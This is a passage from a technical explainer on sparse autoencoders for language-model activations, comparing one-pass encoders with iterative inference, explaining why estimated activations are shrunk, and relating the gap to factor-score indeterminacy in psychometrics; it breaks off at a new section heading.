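If f starts at zero, the first round returns max(sDᵀx − sλ/2, 0). This is a ReLU encoder with W = sDᵀ and a negative bias. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that JumpReLU and TopK encoders are also single steps of this kind, for other sparsity penalties. Further rounds update f using the residual x − Df, the part of x that the current estimate leaves unexplained.

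The three-direction example shows why this helps. A plain ReLU encoder misses the second feature of the code (1, 0.4, 0). The first round of ISTA, with s = 2/3 and a negligible penalty, also misses it and returns (0.53, 0, 0). Subtracting the estimated part of the first feature then removes some of the interference, and the second round returns (0.71, 0.11, 0). After ten rounds the estimate is (0.99, 0.39, 0).

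O'Neill and colleagues' operation counts imply that each round of inference-time optimization takes about as much computation as a full pass through the autoencoder, so 100 rounds take about 100 times as much. Greedy methods such as matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time, are an alternative. O'Neill and colleagues did not use one and note that they may therefore have underestimated inference-time optimization.

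Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether replacing the encoder helps when familiar features occur in new combinations. It should, because an encoder learns which features tend to occur together in its training data, much as the regression score relies on the factor correlations Φ, and new combinations break those patterns. Sparse coding uses only D and the penalty. In their synthetic data, some features occurred together in the test but never in training. The task was to tell from the estimated codes whether one particular feature's strength was above 0.5.

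With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes allowed about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, for anything from 50 to 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared three ways of finding codes with the same decoder in trained autoencoders: the autoencoder's own encoder, FISTA starting from zero, and FISTA starting from the encoder's output. Neither version of FISTA recovered the true features much better than the encoder did, because the decoder columns pointed in substantially wrong directions, which no inference method can correct.

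Using FISTA during training as well gave a much better dictionary, but only at small scale. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active at a time, the mean correlation rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once there were 1,000 training examples. More data did not bring the autoencoders up to that level. With 10,000 features, the correlation for FISTA training fell to about 0.3.

In the conference proceedings abstract of the same paper, Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead conclude that the amortization gap outweighs all other sources of error, and that inference for each input helps substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. The experiments in the full text contradict this, and its own abstract identifies dictionary learning as the limiting factor. The full text is more reliable because it reports the comparison on a fixed decoder and agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' result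 that optimization helps most when the dictionary is correct.

The differences were small on real language-model activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text datasets using activations from Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with codes from dictionary learning with FISTA, 94.6% with codes from a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% with the raw activations. The two sets of codes came from different dictionaries, so the 1.2-point gap doesn't measure how much accuracy the encoder loses. The datasets also were not designed to include new combinations of features.

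Sun and colleagues offer the strongest case against the shared encoder. When they reduced its role, several faults became milder, including absorption, feature splitting (one concept spread over several latents), dead latents and dense latents. This is compatible with the synthetic results. Fewer faults make a set of latents more useful, but they don't show that the activations are closer to the true ones, which nobody can observe in a language model. Because optimizing for every input takes a lot of compute, Sun and colleagues also propose a compromise called LocA-SAE, which groups latents by their angular variance and amortizes within groups instead of across the whole dictionary.

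### Training with better inference

If the dictionary is the main problem, better inference may help most during training, when the estimated codes determine how D changes. Evtimova and LeCun use inference this way for images. For each batch, FISTA finds the codes, and the decoder then learns to reconstruct the images from them. A separate encoder learns to predict FISTA's codes by least squares. This is score regression again, with inferred codes in place of the unknown true ones, so the encoder also learns any errors FISTA makes.

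FISTA also starts from the encoder's prediction, which can reduce the number of steps it needs. A penalty on distance from that prediction keeps the codes close to what the encoder can produce. The encoder is a version of LISTA (learned ISTA), a network that approximates a few rounds of ISTA with trained weights. Since each round can correct the previous one, the rank argument against one-pass encoders does not apply to this encoder.

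*Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) compared such a hybrid, in which a LISTA-style encoder made a first estimate and a few ISTA steps corrected it, with each of its two parts. On images, the hybrid did better than the encoder alone and ran much faster than long iterative inference. This is encouraging, but it is unclear how far the result applies to language models, where features far outnumber dimensions. The networks in the study were compact, their layers were not necessarily overcomplete, and each method learned its own dictionary.

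BeFOND, by Vafaii and colleagues, has no encoder and uses iterative inference both during and after training. On synthetic data, switching off the interactions between latents made the learned dictionary worse, and the effect grew with the overlap between features. So inference that takes competing features into account can improve D as well as f̂.

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents. One test measured how well a single latent detects a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. The RAVEL benchmark measured how well one attribute in the model can be changed without disturbing others.

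| Method | Inference | Detection with one latent | Selective change (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | Iterative | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best one-pass autoencoder with the same training budget | One pass | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Mean-field baseline | Iterative | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The best one-pass autoencoder was a variant of BatchTopK on the detection test and ordinary BatchTopK on RAVEL. The methods differed less when the classifier could use five latents instead of one. BeFOND used ten rounds of inference per input.

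The mean-field baseline used twenty rounds but scored below the one-pass autoencoders on both tests, so BeFOND's advantage can't come from iterative inference alone. The baseline updated its decoder with Adam, a general-purpose optimizer, whereas BeFOND has its own learning rule, designed to learn rare features as quickly as common ones.

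## Why are estimated activations often too small?

An encoder can underestimate activations for three reasons. Regression shrinkage multiplies an estimate by a factor below one. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations, subtracts a constant. Interference changes an estimate by an amount that depends on which other features are active. Only regression shrinkage reduces the expected error. Newer autoencoders largely avoid the subtraction, but their estimates still have errors from interference, wrong supports and wrong dictionaries.

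### Three causes

A regression score averages only ρ times the true score, where ρ is the determinacy, but it has a smaller mean squared error than the Bartlett score. ρ was 0.79 in the four-test example and can be much smaller when features outnumber dimensions. If features were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the best linear encoder for the GPT-2 autoencoder discussed earlier would keep on average only 1/22 of a feature's deviation from its mean. A nonlinear encoder can shrink its estimates far less, because a feature that is clearly on needs little shrinkage.

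To see what the penalty does, take one feature with true activation f, a decoder column of length 1 and no noise. The best estimate a minimises

(f − a)² + λa.

The derivative with respect to the estimate a is −2(f − a) + λ, where f is the true activation. It is zero at a = f − λ/2. With λ = 0.5, an activation of 2 shrinks by an eighth to 1.75, while one of 0.5 shrinks by half to 0.25. Anything below 0.25 becomes zero. How often the feature is active doesn't change these estimates, because it only multiplies the whole expression by a constant.

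When several features are active, the amount also depends on their directions. If the lasso finds the right support S, it returns

f_S − (λ/2)(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹1,

where 1 is a vector of ones. Two perpendicular features lose λ/2 each. Two features with a cosine of 0.6 lose only 0.31λ each, and two with a cosine of −0.5 lose λ.

Interference can also make an estimate too large. An encoder that projects x onto the decoder columns adds the other feature's strength times the cosine between the two directions. Here the other feature has a strength of 1:

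| Cause | True activation 0.5 | True activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression shrinkage, ρ = 0.79 (average) | 0.40 | 1.59 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Interference, cosine −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Interference, cosine 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

Partial feature absorption also weakens a latent's response. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports partial absorption in cases where the strengths of co-occurring features vary relative to each other.

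### Which of them is defensible?

A regression score equals the average true score among cases with that estimate, and Bartlett scores average to the true score among cases that share it. The penalised estimate generally has neither property. Without noise, for example, a true activation of 2 always produces an estimate of 1.75, and no other true activation does. Anyone who knows λ could correct this by adding 0.25 to the estimate.

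Noise in the reading does not usually justify the subtraction. Suppose a feature is certain to be active with a strength of 2, and its reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The reading has a mean squared error of 0.0625, and subtracting 0.25 from it doubles the error to 0.125.

Subtracting a constant is about right if the strengths of active features follow an exponential distribution. The posterior mean for a large reading is then the reading minus a constant equal to the noise variance divided by the average strength. With an average strength of 1 and the same noise, that constant is 0.0625, which corresponds to λ = 0.125, so a λ of 0.5 would subtract four times too much. Researchers usually set λ to get the number of active latents they want, and raising it for that purpose increases the amount subtracted without changing the noise variance.

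The error from interference also fails both criteria. In the three-direction example, the encoder estimates a feature of strength 1 as 1 when it is active alone and as 0.5 when another feature of the same strength is also active, so no single scaling factor makes both estimates correct. The only justification for this error is that a one-pass encoder saves computation.

### The diagnosis and the first repair

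Statisticians have known since the 1990s that the lasso shrinks its estimates. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, showed the same shrinkage in sparse autoencoders. They trained one autoencoder for each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In the first five layers, the reconstructions averaged 84–89% of the length of x.

A reconstruction shorter than x is weak evidence that the penalty has shrunk the activations, though. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that an imperfect reconstruction must have a smaller mean squared length than x even if it is unbiased. In the four-test example, the reconstruction from Bartlett scores has 62% of the mean squared length of x, although Bartlett scores aren't shrunk.

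Wright and Sharkey then multiplied each latent's activation by its own scaling factor and trained these factors without the penalty. They kept the encoder frozen, because training it without the penalty made many more latents active. The scaling factors alone reduced the reconstruction error by 6% and recovered 16% of the prediction quality that the language model lost when the reconstruction replaced x. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%.

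Multiplying a latent's activations by a single factor cannot fully undo a subtraction. Suppose the true activations are 2 and 0.5 equally often, and the penalty subtracts 0.25 from each, leaving 1.75 and 0.25. The best single factor is 1.16, which gives 2.03 and 0.29, so the weak activation is still far too small.

Weak latents needed larger factors, as the derivation predicts. But frequent latents also needed larger factors than rare ones, which the derivation does not explain. Wright and Sharkey distinguish penalty shrinkage from "regression dilution", in which interference adds noise to the encoder's input and so lowers the coefficient the encoder learns. They expected regression dilution to affect rare features most, because more of a rare feature's apparent activations are false alarms. Regression dilution is essentially regression shrinkage, since the lower coefficient is the right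 one for predicting a feature from a noisy reading. Their repair could not remove this shrinkage, and should not if the goal is to minimize mean squared error.

### Separating detection from magnitude

An ordinary encoder subtracts a constant from each reading. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) noted that a ReLU with an encoder bias acts as a shrinkage function for positive values. With a bias of −0.25, a reading of 0.2 becomes 0, which is useful if it was only interference, but a reading of 2 also shrinks, to 1.75. Longer encoder rows can compensate on average, but then strong activations come out too large and weak ones too small.

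In the Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a gate determines whether a latent is active, and a separate path with its own scale and bias estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's positive pre-activations. The gate's on/off step provides no gradient, so training also needs a loss that measures how well those pre-activations reconstruct x through a frozen copy of the decoder.

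The gated encoder is equivalent to JumpReLU because its two paths use the same encoder directions. JumpReLU keeps a reading of 2 at 2 instead of lowering it to 1.75. The signed latents of Wieciech and colleagues also use thresholds to choose which latents are active, without subtracting the thresholds from the activations.

Keeping the full reading also keeps all of its noise, so the gain in accuracy can be modest. For the single 0/1 feature considered earlier, JumpReLU has a mean squared error of 0.0029 at its best threshold (about 0.76), compared with 0.0032 for the lasso.

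To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the relative reconstruction bias

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x].

γ is the single number that minimizes squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it, so a value below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. If an autoencoder always reconstructs 2 as 1.75, γ is 0.875. Ordinary autoencoders had γ below 1, and increasing λ lowered it further. Gated autoencoders had γ close to 1 in both a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B.

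When γ is 1, the best straight line for predicting x from x̂ has a slope of 1. This resembles the unbiasedness of regression scores, except that it concerns x, which includes noise, rather than f. In the four-test example, Bartlett scores have a γ of 1 and regression scores have a γ of 0.79, even though the regression scores are more accurate. So when the data are noisy, we can't use γ alone to distinguish penalty shrinkage from regression shrinkage.

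Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for comparable reconstruction. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept an ordinary autoencoder's directions and learned only a new scale and bias for its magnitudes, the shrinkage disappeared but most of this performance gap remained. They conclude that the gated version also learns better encoder and decoder directions. The penalty therefore also worsened the directions learned during training, which later rescaling does not correct.

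TopK autoencoders also avoid the subtraction, because they need no penalty. Both methods predate the diagnosis of this problem. Gao and colleagues trace TopK autoencoders to 2013 and JumpReLU, under a different name, to 2014.

### Freezing the support and re-fitting the magnitudes

Gao and colleagues tested directly whether the activations were too small. They ran the encoder, recorded which latents were active, and then adjusted only those activations to minimise the reconstruction error. They kept the decoder fixed and the activations non-negative. Similar steps already existed in k-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm, and in the relaxed lasso.

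The re-fit raised activations on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders. It improved reconstruction in both but closed only part of the gap between the two types.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test in an audit on synthetic data. A small network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, keeping 22 of them and dropping the other 10. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the compressed vectors and compared an L1 version with a TopK version at nearly the same sparsity:

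| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Reduction in reconstruction error after the re-fit | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Average change in active magnitudes | +22.5% | −0.05% |

Penalty shrinkage predicts the L1 result. The TopK activations were also inaccurate, since correcting them removed almost two thirds of the error, but some corrections were upward and others downward, and they cancelled on average. Bal attributes the inaccuracy to training that stops short of the exact optimum. Interference is another likely cause, because the estimates that TopK keeps include it.

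The 91% is a reduction in the L1 autoencoder's own error, whereas Gao and colleagues measured how much closer the re-fit brought ReLU autoencoders to TopK. In the audit, the re-fit may have brought the L1 error below TopK's, since applying the percentage reductions to the average errors over three training runs would leave 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. Good reconstruction after a re-fit is still poor evidence of a good dictionary, because the L1 dictionaries contained a close match for only 77% of the 22 features on average, while the TopK dictionaries matched all of them.

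### The re-fit as a Bartlett score

Leaving the decoder's constant aside, the re-fit minimises

‖x − D_S a‖², with a ≥ 0,

where D_S contains the columns of the active latents. With uncorrelated noise of equal strength in all coordinates, this is the Bartlett score for a given support, except that it cannot be negative. When all the unconstrained estimates are positive, the two are identical. In the three-direction example, the re-fit turns the lasso's (0.8, 0.8, 0) back into the true code (1, 1, 0).

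Like any Bartlett score, the re-fit doesn't use the distribution of strengths, so it also undoes regression shrinkage. In the four-test example, it would raise the regression score by 26%, from 0.79 to 1.00, and make it less accurate on average. A rise after a re-fit shows that larger activations fit x better, but not that the true activations are larger. This distinction matters little in Bal's data because there is no added noise. Nobody knows how much noise of this kind a language model's activation vectors contain.

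The re-fit is also somewhat biased, because the encoder used the same x to choose the support. Suppose a feature has a true activation of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the latent becomes active when the noisy reading exceeds 0.5. The latent is active half the time, and its re-fitted activation then averages 0.70, because the lower readings that would have balanced the average were set to zero.

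Re-fitting can change the results of interventions in real models. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-fitted the active latents of published autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models. They then transferred a small group of features from one sentence to another to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". In a test on Llama, the encoder's own activations caused 175 switches in 304 attempts. The re-fitted activations, rescaled to make a change of the same overall length, failed to cause 11 of these switches and caused 1 new one. When the researchers instead scaled each change to have the same overall effect on the model's predictions, the two sets of activations produced the same outcome in every attempt. Zhang and colleagues stress that agreement with the encoder doesn't show which activations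 are correct.

### A wrong support or a wrong dictionary

The re-fit cannot activate a latent that the encoder left at zero. For the code (1, 0.4, 0) in the three-direction example, the ReLU encoder returns (0.8, 0, 0). The best activation for the first direction alone is 0.8, so the re-fit changes nothing. The test would therefore detect no shrinkage, although the first activation is 20% too small and the second is missing.

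The audit also contains such misses. In the TopK autoencoder that matched all 22 features, the best-matching latents for two of them never became active when Bal presented those features alone. Each of the two features points almost exactly opposite to another feature. The autoencoder had learned one latent for both ends of each axis, and that latent responds only to the positive end. Its decoder column lay on the right axis, with an absolute cosine above 0.999, but a re-fit would leave the activation at zero. These figures come from a single small model, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. *A is for Absorption* documents another source of misses, feature absorption, in autoencoders for language models.

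If the dictionary is wrong, the activations can be wrong even when the fit is perfect. In the dictionary where "dog" has absorbed "animal", the lasso represents a dog text with the dog latent alone, at an activation slightly below 1.41. The re-fit raises that activation to 1.41 and reconstructs x perfectly, but the estimate for "animal" is still zero.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found the same limit with a more powerful correction that could also change the support. They trained autoencoders on synthetic vectors with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, then replaced the encoder's activations with those from FISTA, the iterative solver for the lasso. The decoder stayed fixed. The table compares the estimated activations with the true ones:

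| Autoencoder | Average cosine between learned and true columns | Correlation from encoder | Correlation from FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, about 3,000 latents | 0.98 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU, about 9,000 latents | 0.78 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| TopK, about 12,000 latents | 0.18 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

In the last case, the reconstruction still explained more of the variance in x (42%, up from 40%), even though the new activations were no closer to the true ones.

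### Does the penalty have any use?

A penalty that harms the estimates may still help training find a better dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a direction in which activation vectors vary especially strongly. An autoencoder can represent this direction with one latent, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. TopK does not penalise using several latents as long as the number of active latents stays within its limit. An L1 penalty favours the single aligned latent, because two latents at 60 degrees on either side of the direction would each need an activation of 1 to replace one aligned latent with an activation of 1. Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK autoencoder also made the dictionaries from different training runs more similar.

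The penalty can determine which features are active during training without setting their final magnitudes. Choi and colleagues' method uses FISTA with an L1 penalty to select the active features for each input, re-fits those features' activations without the penalty, and only then updates the dictionary. Without the re-fit, the update would use activations that understate each column's contribution. The method recovered both the dictionary and the activations almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings, including those where ordinary autoencoders failed. It also discourages similar columns from being active together, so we can't tell from this result alone how much the re-fit contributed.

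## What is factor-score indeterminacy?

Factor-score indeterminacy means that different sets of scores fit the same factor model and the same data equally well, even when the analyst knows the loadings exactly. More computation or more data would reduce the errors described so far that come from a fast encoder or a wrong dictionary, but the indeterminacy would remain.

### Rotation is a different problem

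In *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, Steiger distinguishes factor indeterminacy from two problems that concern D and Ψ. With very few tests, the data may not determine the unique variances. For example, two tests of one ability provide only one correlation, and a correlation of 0.48 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 or of 0.96 and 0.5.

With more tests, the analyst can usually work out Ψ but still has to choose among the equally good rotations mentioned earlier. Rotating uncorrelated factors replaces D with DT and f with Tᵀf, for some rotation matrix T. Anyone who knows a pupil's old scores can calculate the new ones, which contain the same information. The unique factors e stay the same.

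Under factor indeterminacy, D stays the same while f and e can change. This is easiest to see in a model with a single factor, where the scores are still indeterminate even though the only possible rotation is to flip the factor's sign.

Steiger stresses that this isn't a sampling problem. Testing a million pupils instead of 500 would give more accurate loadings, but each pupil would still have only as many results as there are tests.

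### More unknowns than results

In the example with four tests of one ability, each result of a pupil satisfies

xⱼ = 0.7f + eⱼ.

That makes four equations with five unknowns, the ability and four unique factors. In general, p results give p equations with m + p unknowns, the m common factors and p unique ones. Peeters calls this the simplest way to see the problem.

Any ability score is possible for a single pupil considered alone. The pupil with results of 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 could have an ability of 3, with unique factors of −0.9, −1.2, −1.6 and −1.9. However, the model also restricts the scores of the whole group. Ability must have a variance of 1 and no correlation with the unique factors, and the unique factors must have the covariance matrix Ψ. Giving every pupil a score of 3, for example, would make the variance 0. These restrictions might leave only one acceptable set of scores,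 so counting the unknowns isn't enough to show whether the scores are determined.

### Guttman's construction

They leave infinitely many. In 1955 the psychometrician Louis Guttman gave a general recipe for producing them. Start with the regression score f̂_R, whose errors have the covariance matrix V = (Φ⁻¹ + J)⁻¹. Regression scores vary too little, and V is exactly the covariance they lack. The recipe fills the gap with an arbitrary variable:

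f′ = f̂_R + V^½ s.

Here V^½ is a matrix square root of V, and s contains m variables with a variance of 1 that are uncorrelated with each other and with every test. If the model requires normal distributions, s must also be normal and independent of x. Any s that meets these conditions will do, including one produced by a random number generator.

The new unique factors are e′ = x − Df′, so the equation x = Df′ + e′ holds for every pupil by definition. The remaining requirements take three short checks:

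- The covariance matrix of f̂_R is Φ − V, and the arbitrary part adds V, so f′ has covariance matrix Φ.
- Since s is uncorrelated with x, f′ has the same covariance with x as the true factors, Cov(x, f′) = DΦ. Therefore Cov(e′, f′) = DΦ − DΦ = 0.
- It follows that Cov(e′) = Cov(e′, x) = Σ − DΦDᵀ = Ψ.

In the four-test example, V is the single number 0.21, and its square root is 0.45. The pupil's regression score is 0.79. Suppose the pupil's random number s is 1. Adding the arbitrary part gives an ability of 1.25, and subtracting it gives 0.34. When each pupil has their own random number, applying either rule to all pupils satisfies the model perfectly.

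The recipe also produces every variable that satisfies the model. Any such variable has covariance ΦDᵀ with the tests, so its best linear prediction from x is f̂_R, and the remainder is uncorrelated with x and has covariance V. The true ability is therefore one of these versions, and its "arbitrary" part is the part that cannot be predicted linearly from the four tests.

An analyst who wants to avoid indeterminacy can use component analysis, which requires every score to be a combination of the test results. Steiger points out that common factors, unlike components, can't be constructed from the tests alone. Component scores are determinate, but their residuals can't meet the factor model's requirement that they be uncorrelated.

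### How different can two versions be?

Take two valid versions of one factor, f̂_R + u′ and f̂_R + u″. Each arbitrary part has a variance of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the determinacy, and both are uncorrelated with f̂_R. The versions have a variance of 1, so their correlation equals their covariance,

ρ + Cov(u′, u″).

The covariance of u′ and u″ can't fall below −(1 − ρ), which it reaches when u″ = −u′. The smallest possible correlation is therefore

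ρ − (1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1.

With four tests, this minimum correlation is 2 × 0.79 − 1 = 0.59. At a determinacy of 0.5, the minimum is zero. A regression score then still correlates 0.71 with the true factor, which many researchers would consider respectable, but two uncorrelated variables can both qualify as the factor. Below 0.5, two versions of the factor can be negatively correlated.

Peeters pictures the versions as lines on the surface of a cone, with the regression score as its axis. The cosine of the angle between two lines is the correlation between the variables they represent. At a determinacy of 0.5, each version is 45 degrees from the axis, so two versions on opposite sides of the cone are perpendicular.

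The table gives determinacy and the smallest correlation for tests with equal loadings:

| Tests | Determinacy, loadings of 0.7 | Smallest correlation | Determinacy, loadings of 0.3 | Smallest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.28 | −0.43 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Researchers have to decide how much determinacy is enough. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) sets a minimum of 50% shared variance between score and factor and describes 80% or 90% as more reasonable. At these three levels, the smallest possible correlations between two sets of factor scores that fit the model equally well are 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If every test has a loading of 0.7, five tests are enough to reach 80% and ten are enough to reach 90%.

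The smallest correlation is a worst case because it compares two versions whose arbitrary parts are exact opposites. If the arbitrary parts are unrelated, the versions correlate at ρ, which is 0.79 with four tests. Ward, in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, uses the worst case as a cautious estimate of reliability for repeated measurements. In the four-test example, this estimate is 0.59, well below the summed results' reliability of 0.79.

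At the other extreme, a determinacy of zero means the tests contain no information about the factor, and the smallest correlation is −1. Peeters connects this case with posterior collapse, a known failure of variational autoencoders in which a latent has the same distribution after seeing the data as before. Others have attributed posterior collapse to the training method, but Peeters regards it as factor indeterminacy in a newer model. The mathematics supports this view for linear models. For deep networks, Peeters offers a thought experiment, which doesn't rule out the training method as a further cause.

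### Uncertainty, distributional deviance and non-uniqueness

Peeters distinguishes three senses of indeterminacy.

*Uncertainty* means that the estimate differs from the true score.

*Distributional deviance* means that the estimates don't have the distribution that the model specifies for the factors. In the four-test example, regression scores have a variance of 0.79 instead of 1. The unique factors estimated from the regression scores have a covariance of 0.14 with those scores and −0.10 with each other, but the model requires both covariances to be zero.

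*Non-uniqueness* means that an analyst can construct infinitely many sets of scores that all follow the model but give the same pupil different scores. Guttman's recipe is one way to construct them.

V determines the size of all three problems, so none of them disappears unless the others do. In the example, the mean squared error, the variance missing from the regression scores, and the variance of the arbitrary part are all 0.21.

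Fixing only one of these defects can make another worse. A version built with random numbers has the right distribution, but its mean squared error as an estimate of true ability is 0.41, twice that of the regression score. Rescaling the regression score to a variance of 1 loses much less accuracy, but the rescaled score still has a covariance of 0.09 with each estimated unique factor.

With several factors, the correlations between scores can also be wrong. In the earlier battery of eight tests, verbal and numerical ability correlate 0.50, but their regression scores correlate 0.59. *The trade-off between factor score determinacy and the preservation of inter-factor correlations* (2023) examines scores that correct this and how much determinacy is lost as a result. In the eight-test battery, the correction lowers the verbal score's correlation with true verbal ability only from 0.896 to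 0.895.

### When more tests remove indeterminacy

For one factor with uncorrelated noise, 1 − ρ = 1/(1 + J), so indeterminacy vanishes if further tests make J grow without limit. Peeters extends an earlier result of Guttman's to models with several correlated factors and proves that V shrinks to zero as the number of tests grows without bound. The theorem has these main conditions:

- The same kind of model, with identified loadings and noise, holds however many tests the analyst adds.
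- The number of factors stays finite.
- Each factor keeps a fixed share of the tests as its indicators, the tests that load on it.
- The non-zero loadings, measured relative to the noise, don't become arbitrarily small.
- Loadings and correlated noise never happen to cancel exactly.

The limit on weak loadings is essential. Suppose the first test contributes 1 to J and each further test contributes half as much as the one before. J never reaches 2, so determinacy stays below 2/3 however many tests are added, and there are always two versions of the factor whose correlation is below 1/3.

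These conditions aren't quite sufficient. The proof also assumes that the columns of loadings become nearly perpendicular as tests accumulate, which is typical of random columns but doesn't follow from the conditions. Suppose two uncorrelated abilities each have four tests of their own with loadings of 0.7, and all further tests have loadings of 0.5 on both. The further tests measure the sum of the two abilities more and more precisely but provide no information about their difference. The determinacy of each ability can't rise above 0.90, and two versions of it can have a correlation as low as 0.79. To exclude such cases, the smallest eigenvalue of J must also grow without bound, so that the tests eventually determine every combination of the factors.

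With that addition, the result doesn't depend on normality, because V involves only variances and covariances. It also doesn't require as many test results as unknowns. With 400 tests of one ability, there are still 401 unknowns, but the arbitrary part has become very small.

Peeters concludes from this that the factor model suits data with hundreds or thousands of variables, such as images or laboratory measurements, better than it suits traditional questionnaires. Peeters also concludes that penalties setting many loadings to zero make the loadings easier to read but reduce determinacy, and that factors of factors, such as a general ability inferred from a handful of narrower ones, are likely to be highly indeterminate because they have so few indicators.

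Steiger objects to defending the factor model by appealing to an infinite supply of tests. He argues that assuming the present factors will persist through those tests begs the question, because nobody has seen the tests. Stanley Mulaik had suggested adding new tests in a series of studies and checking whether the old factors survive. Steiger thinks this does not solve the problem, because the factors are still only as determinate as the latest battery makes them.

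A fifth test rules out some versions of the factor. If it measures the same ability with a loading of 0.7, a valid version must correlate 0.70 with it. A version that an analyst built from the first four tests and random numbers correlates only 0.56 with it, so it is not valid. But Guttman's recipe also works for five tests, and the smallest correlation between the resulting versions is 0.66. More tests narrow the range, as the theorem implies, but Steiger is right that no finite number of tests eliminates it.

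### One unknown variable or many?

The debate over what this indeterminacy means is almost a century old. In Peeters's account, it began with E. B. Wilson, who pointed out in a 1928 review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man* that more than one variable could serve as Spearman's general intelligence factor. In the 1930s, H. T. H. Piaggio split that factor into a determinate and an indeterminate part and showed that the indeterminate part vanishes in an infinitely long battery of tests. Kestelman extended the result to several uncorrelated factors, and Guttman extended it to correlated ones. Interest faded in the 1960s, but Schönemann and Wang revived it in the 1970s.

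In the 1980s, the statistician David Bartholomew argued that factor-score indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty about a random variable. After seeing the test results, we know the factor's distribution but not its value. Assuming normality, the ability of the pupil in the example has a posterior mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so a 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 1.68. On this view, psychometricians had mistaken this uncertainty for a defect of the model, and the remedy is to report the interval.

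Maraun (1996) rejects this in *Metaphor Taken as Math*. Maraun argues that the dispute is about what makes it correct to call a variable a common factor of the tests. The model's equations supply the criterion, and infinitely many variables meet it. A posterior distribution seems to describe uncertainty about one particular variable only because people bring in ideas from outside the model, such as a hidden ability to be discovered. The equation y² = 4 is a rough analogy. Someone who is unsure whether y is 2 or −2 assumes that one of them is the real y, and nothing in the equation supports that assumption.

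The two positions rest on the same mathematics, so no calculation can decide between them. Drawing a random value from each pupil's posterior distribution is the same as Guttman's construction, with s as the random draw. Bartholomew would call the result a plausible guess at the factor, while Maraun would call it a factor.

Bartholomew and Maraun disagree about whether anything besides the equations can single out one version of the factor. If a real ability helped to cause the test results, it is the factor of interest, and a version made with random numbers only imitates its correlations. Bartholomew's interval is then a sensible description of what we don't know. Maraun's point still limits what a good fit can prove, since the imitation fits equally well, but other evidence might favour the real ability.

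Some defenders of factor analysis replied that almost all psychological measurement would fail Maraun's standard, including item response theory, the usual method for scoring large examinations. They proposed defining a factor through a whole domain of behaviour, which the tests in a battery only sample, and admitted that researchers seldom define their concepts carefully enough for this. The proposal also depends on tests that nobody has given, so Steiger's charge of circularity applies unless researchers can describe the domain without mentioning the factor.

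*Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) agrees with Bartholomew that indeterminacy is uncertainty, but argues that it is a fundamental threat to validity because it blurs the link between a factor and the concept the factor is supposed to represent. In the physical sciences, a statement of uncertainty is an essential part of any measurement, but users of factor analysis mostly ignore indeterminacy.

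Indeterminacy becomes apparent when researchers relate a factor to a variable outside the battery. Steiger, in *The Relationship between External Variables and Common Factors*, derives the range of correlations that a factor can have with such a variable. Suppose a final exam has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the four tests. By Guttman's construction, the exam's correlation with ability can be anything from 0.06 to 0.84, depending on the version of ability used. Assuming that the exam and the tests are related only through ability narrows this range to a single value, 0.4/0.7 = 0.57.

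Peeters recommends calculating the posterior distribution but denies that this solves the problem. The regression score, which is the posterior's most plausible point, still has the wrong variance and doesn't satisfy the model, and when the posterior is wide, very different placements of the same pupil are all fairly plausible. Peeters proposes collecting many more variables to solve this. As V approaches zero, all versions of the factor converge on the regression score, and it no longer matters in practice which of them is the real one. Peeters then accepts a factor as real if the model describes how the data arose and the scores are determinate, whether or not anyone can name it.

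## Is the gap between estimated and true activations a case of indeterminacy?

Only part of the gap is indeterminacy. An encoder's mean squared error is the uncertainty about the true activations f that remains once x is known, plus the encoder's mean squared distance from the best possible estimate. Only the first part corresponds to factor-score indeterminacy. Its size depends on the noise, how many features are active at once and whether the dictionary is known.

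### Splitting the error

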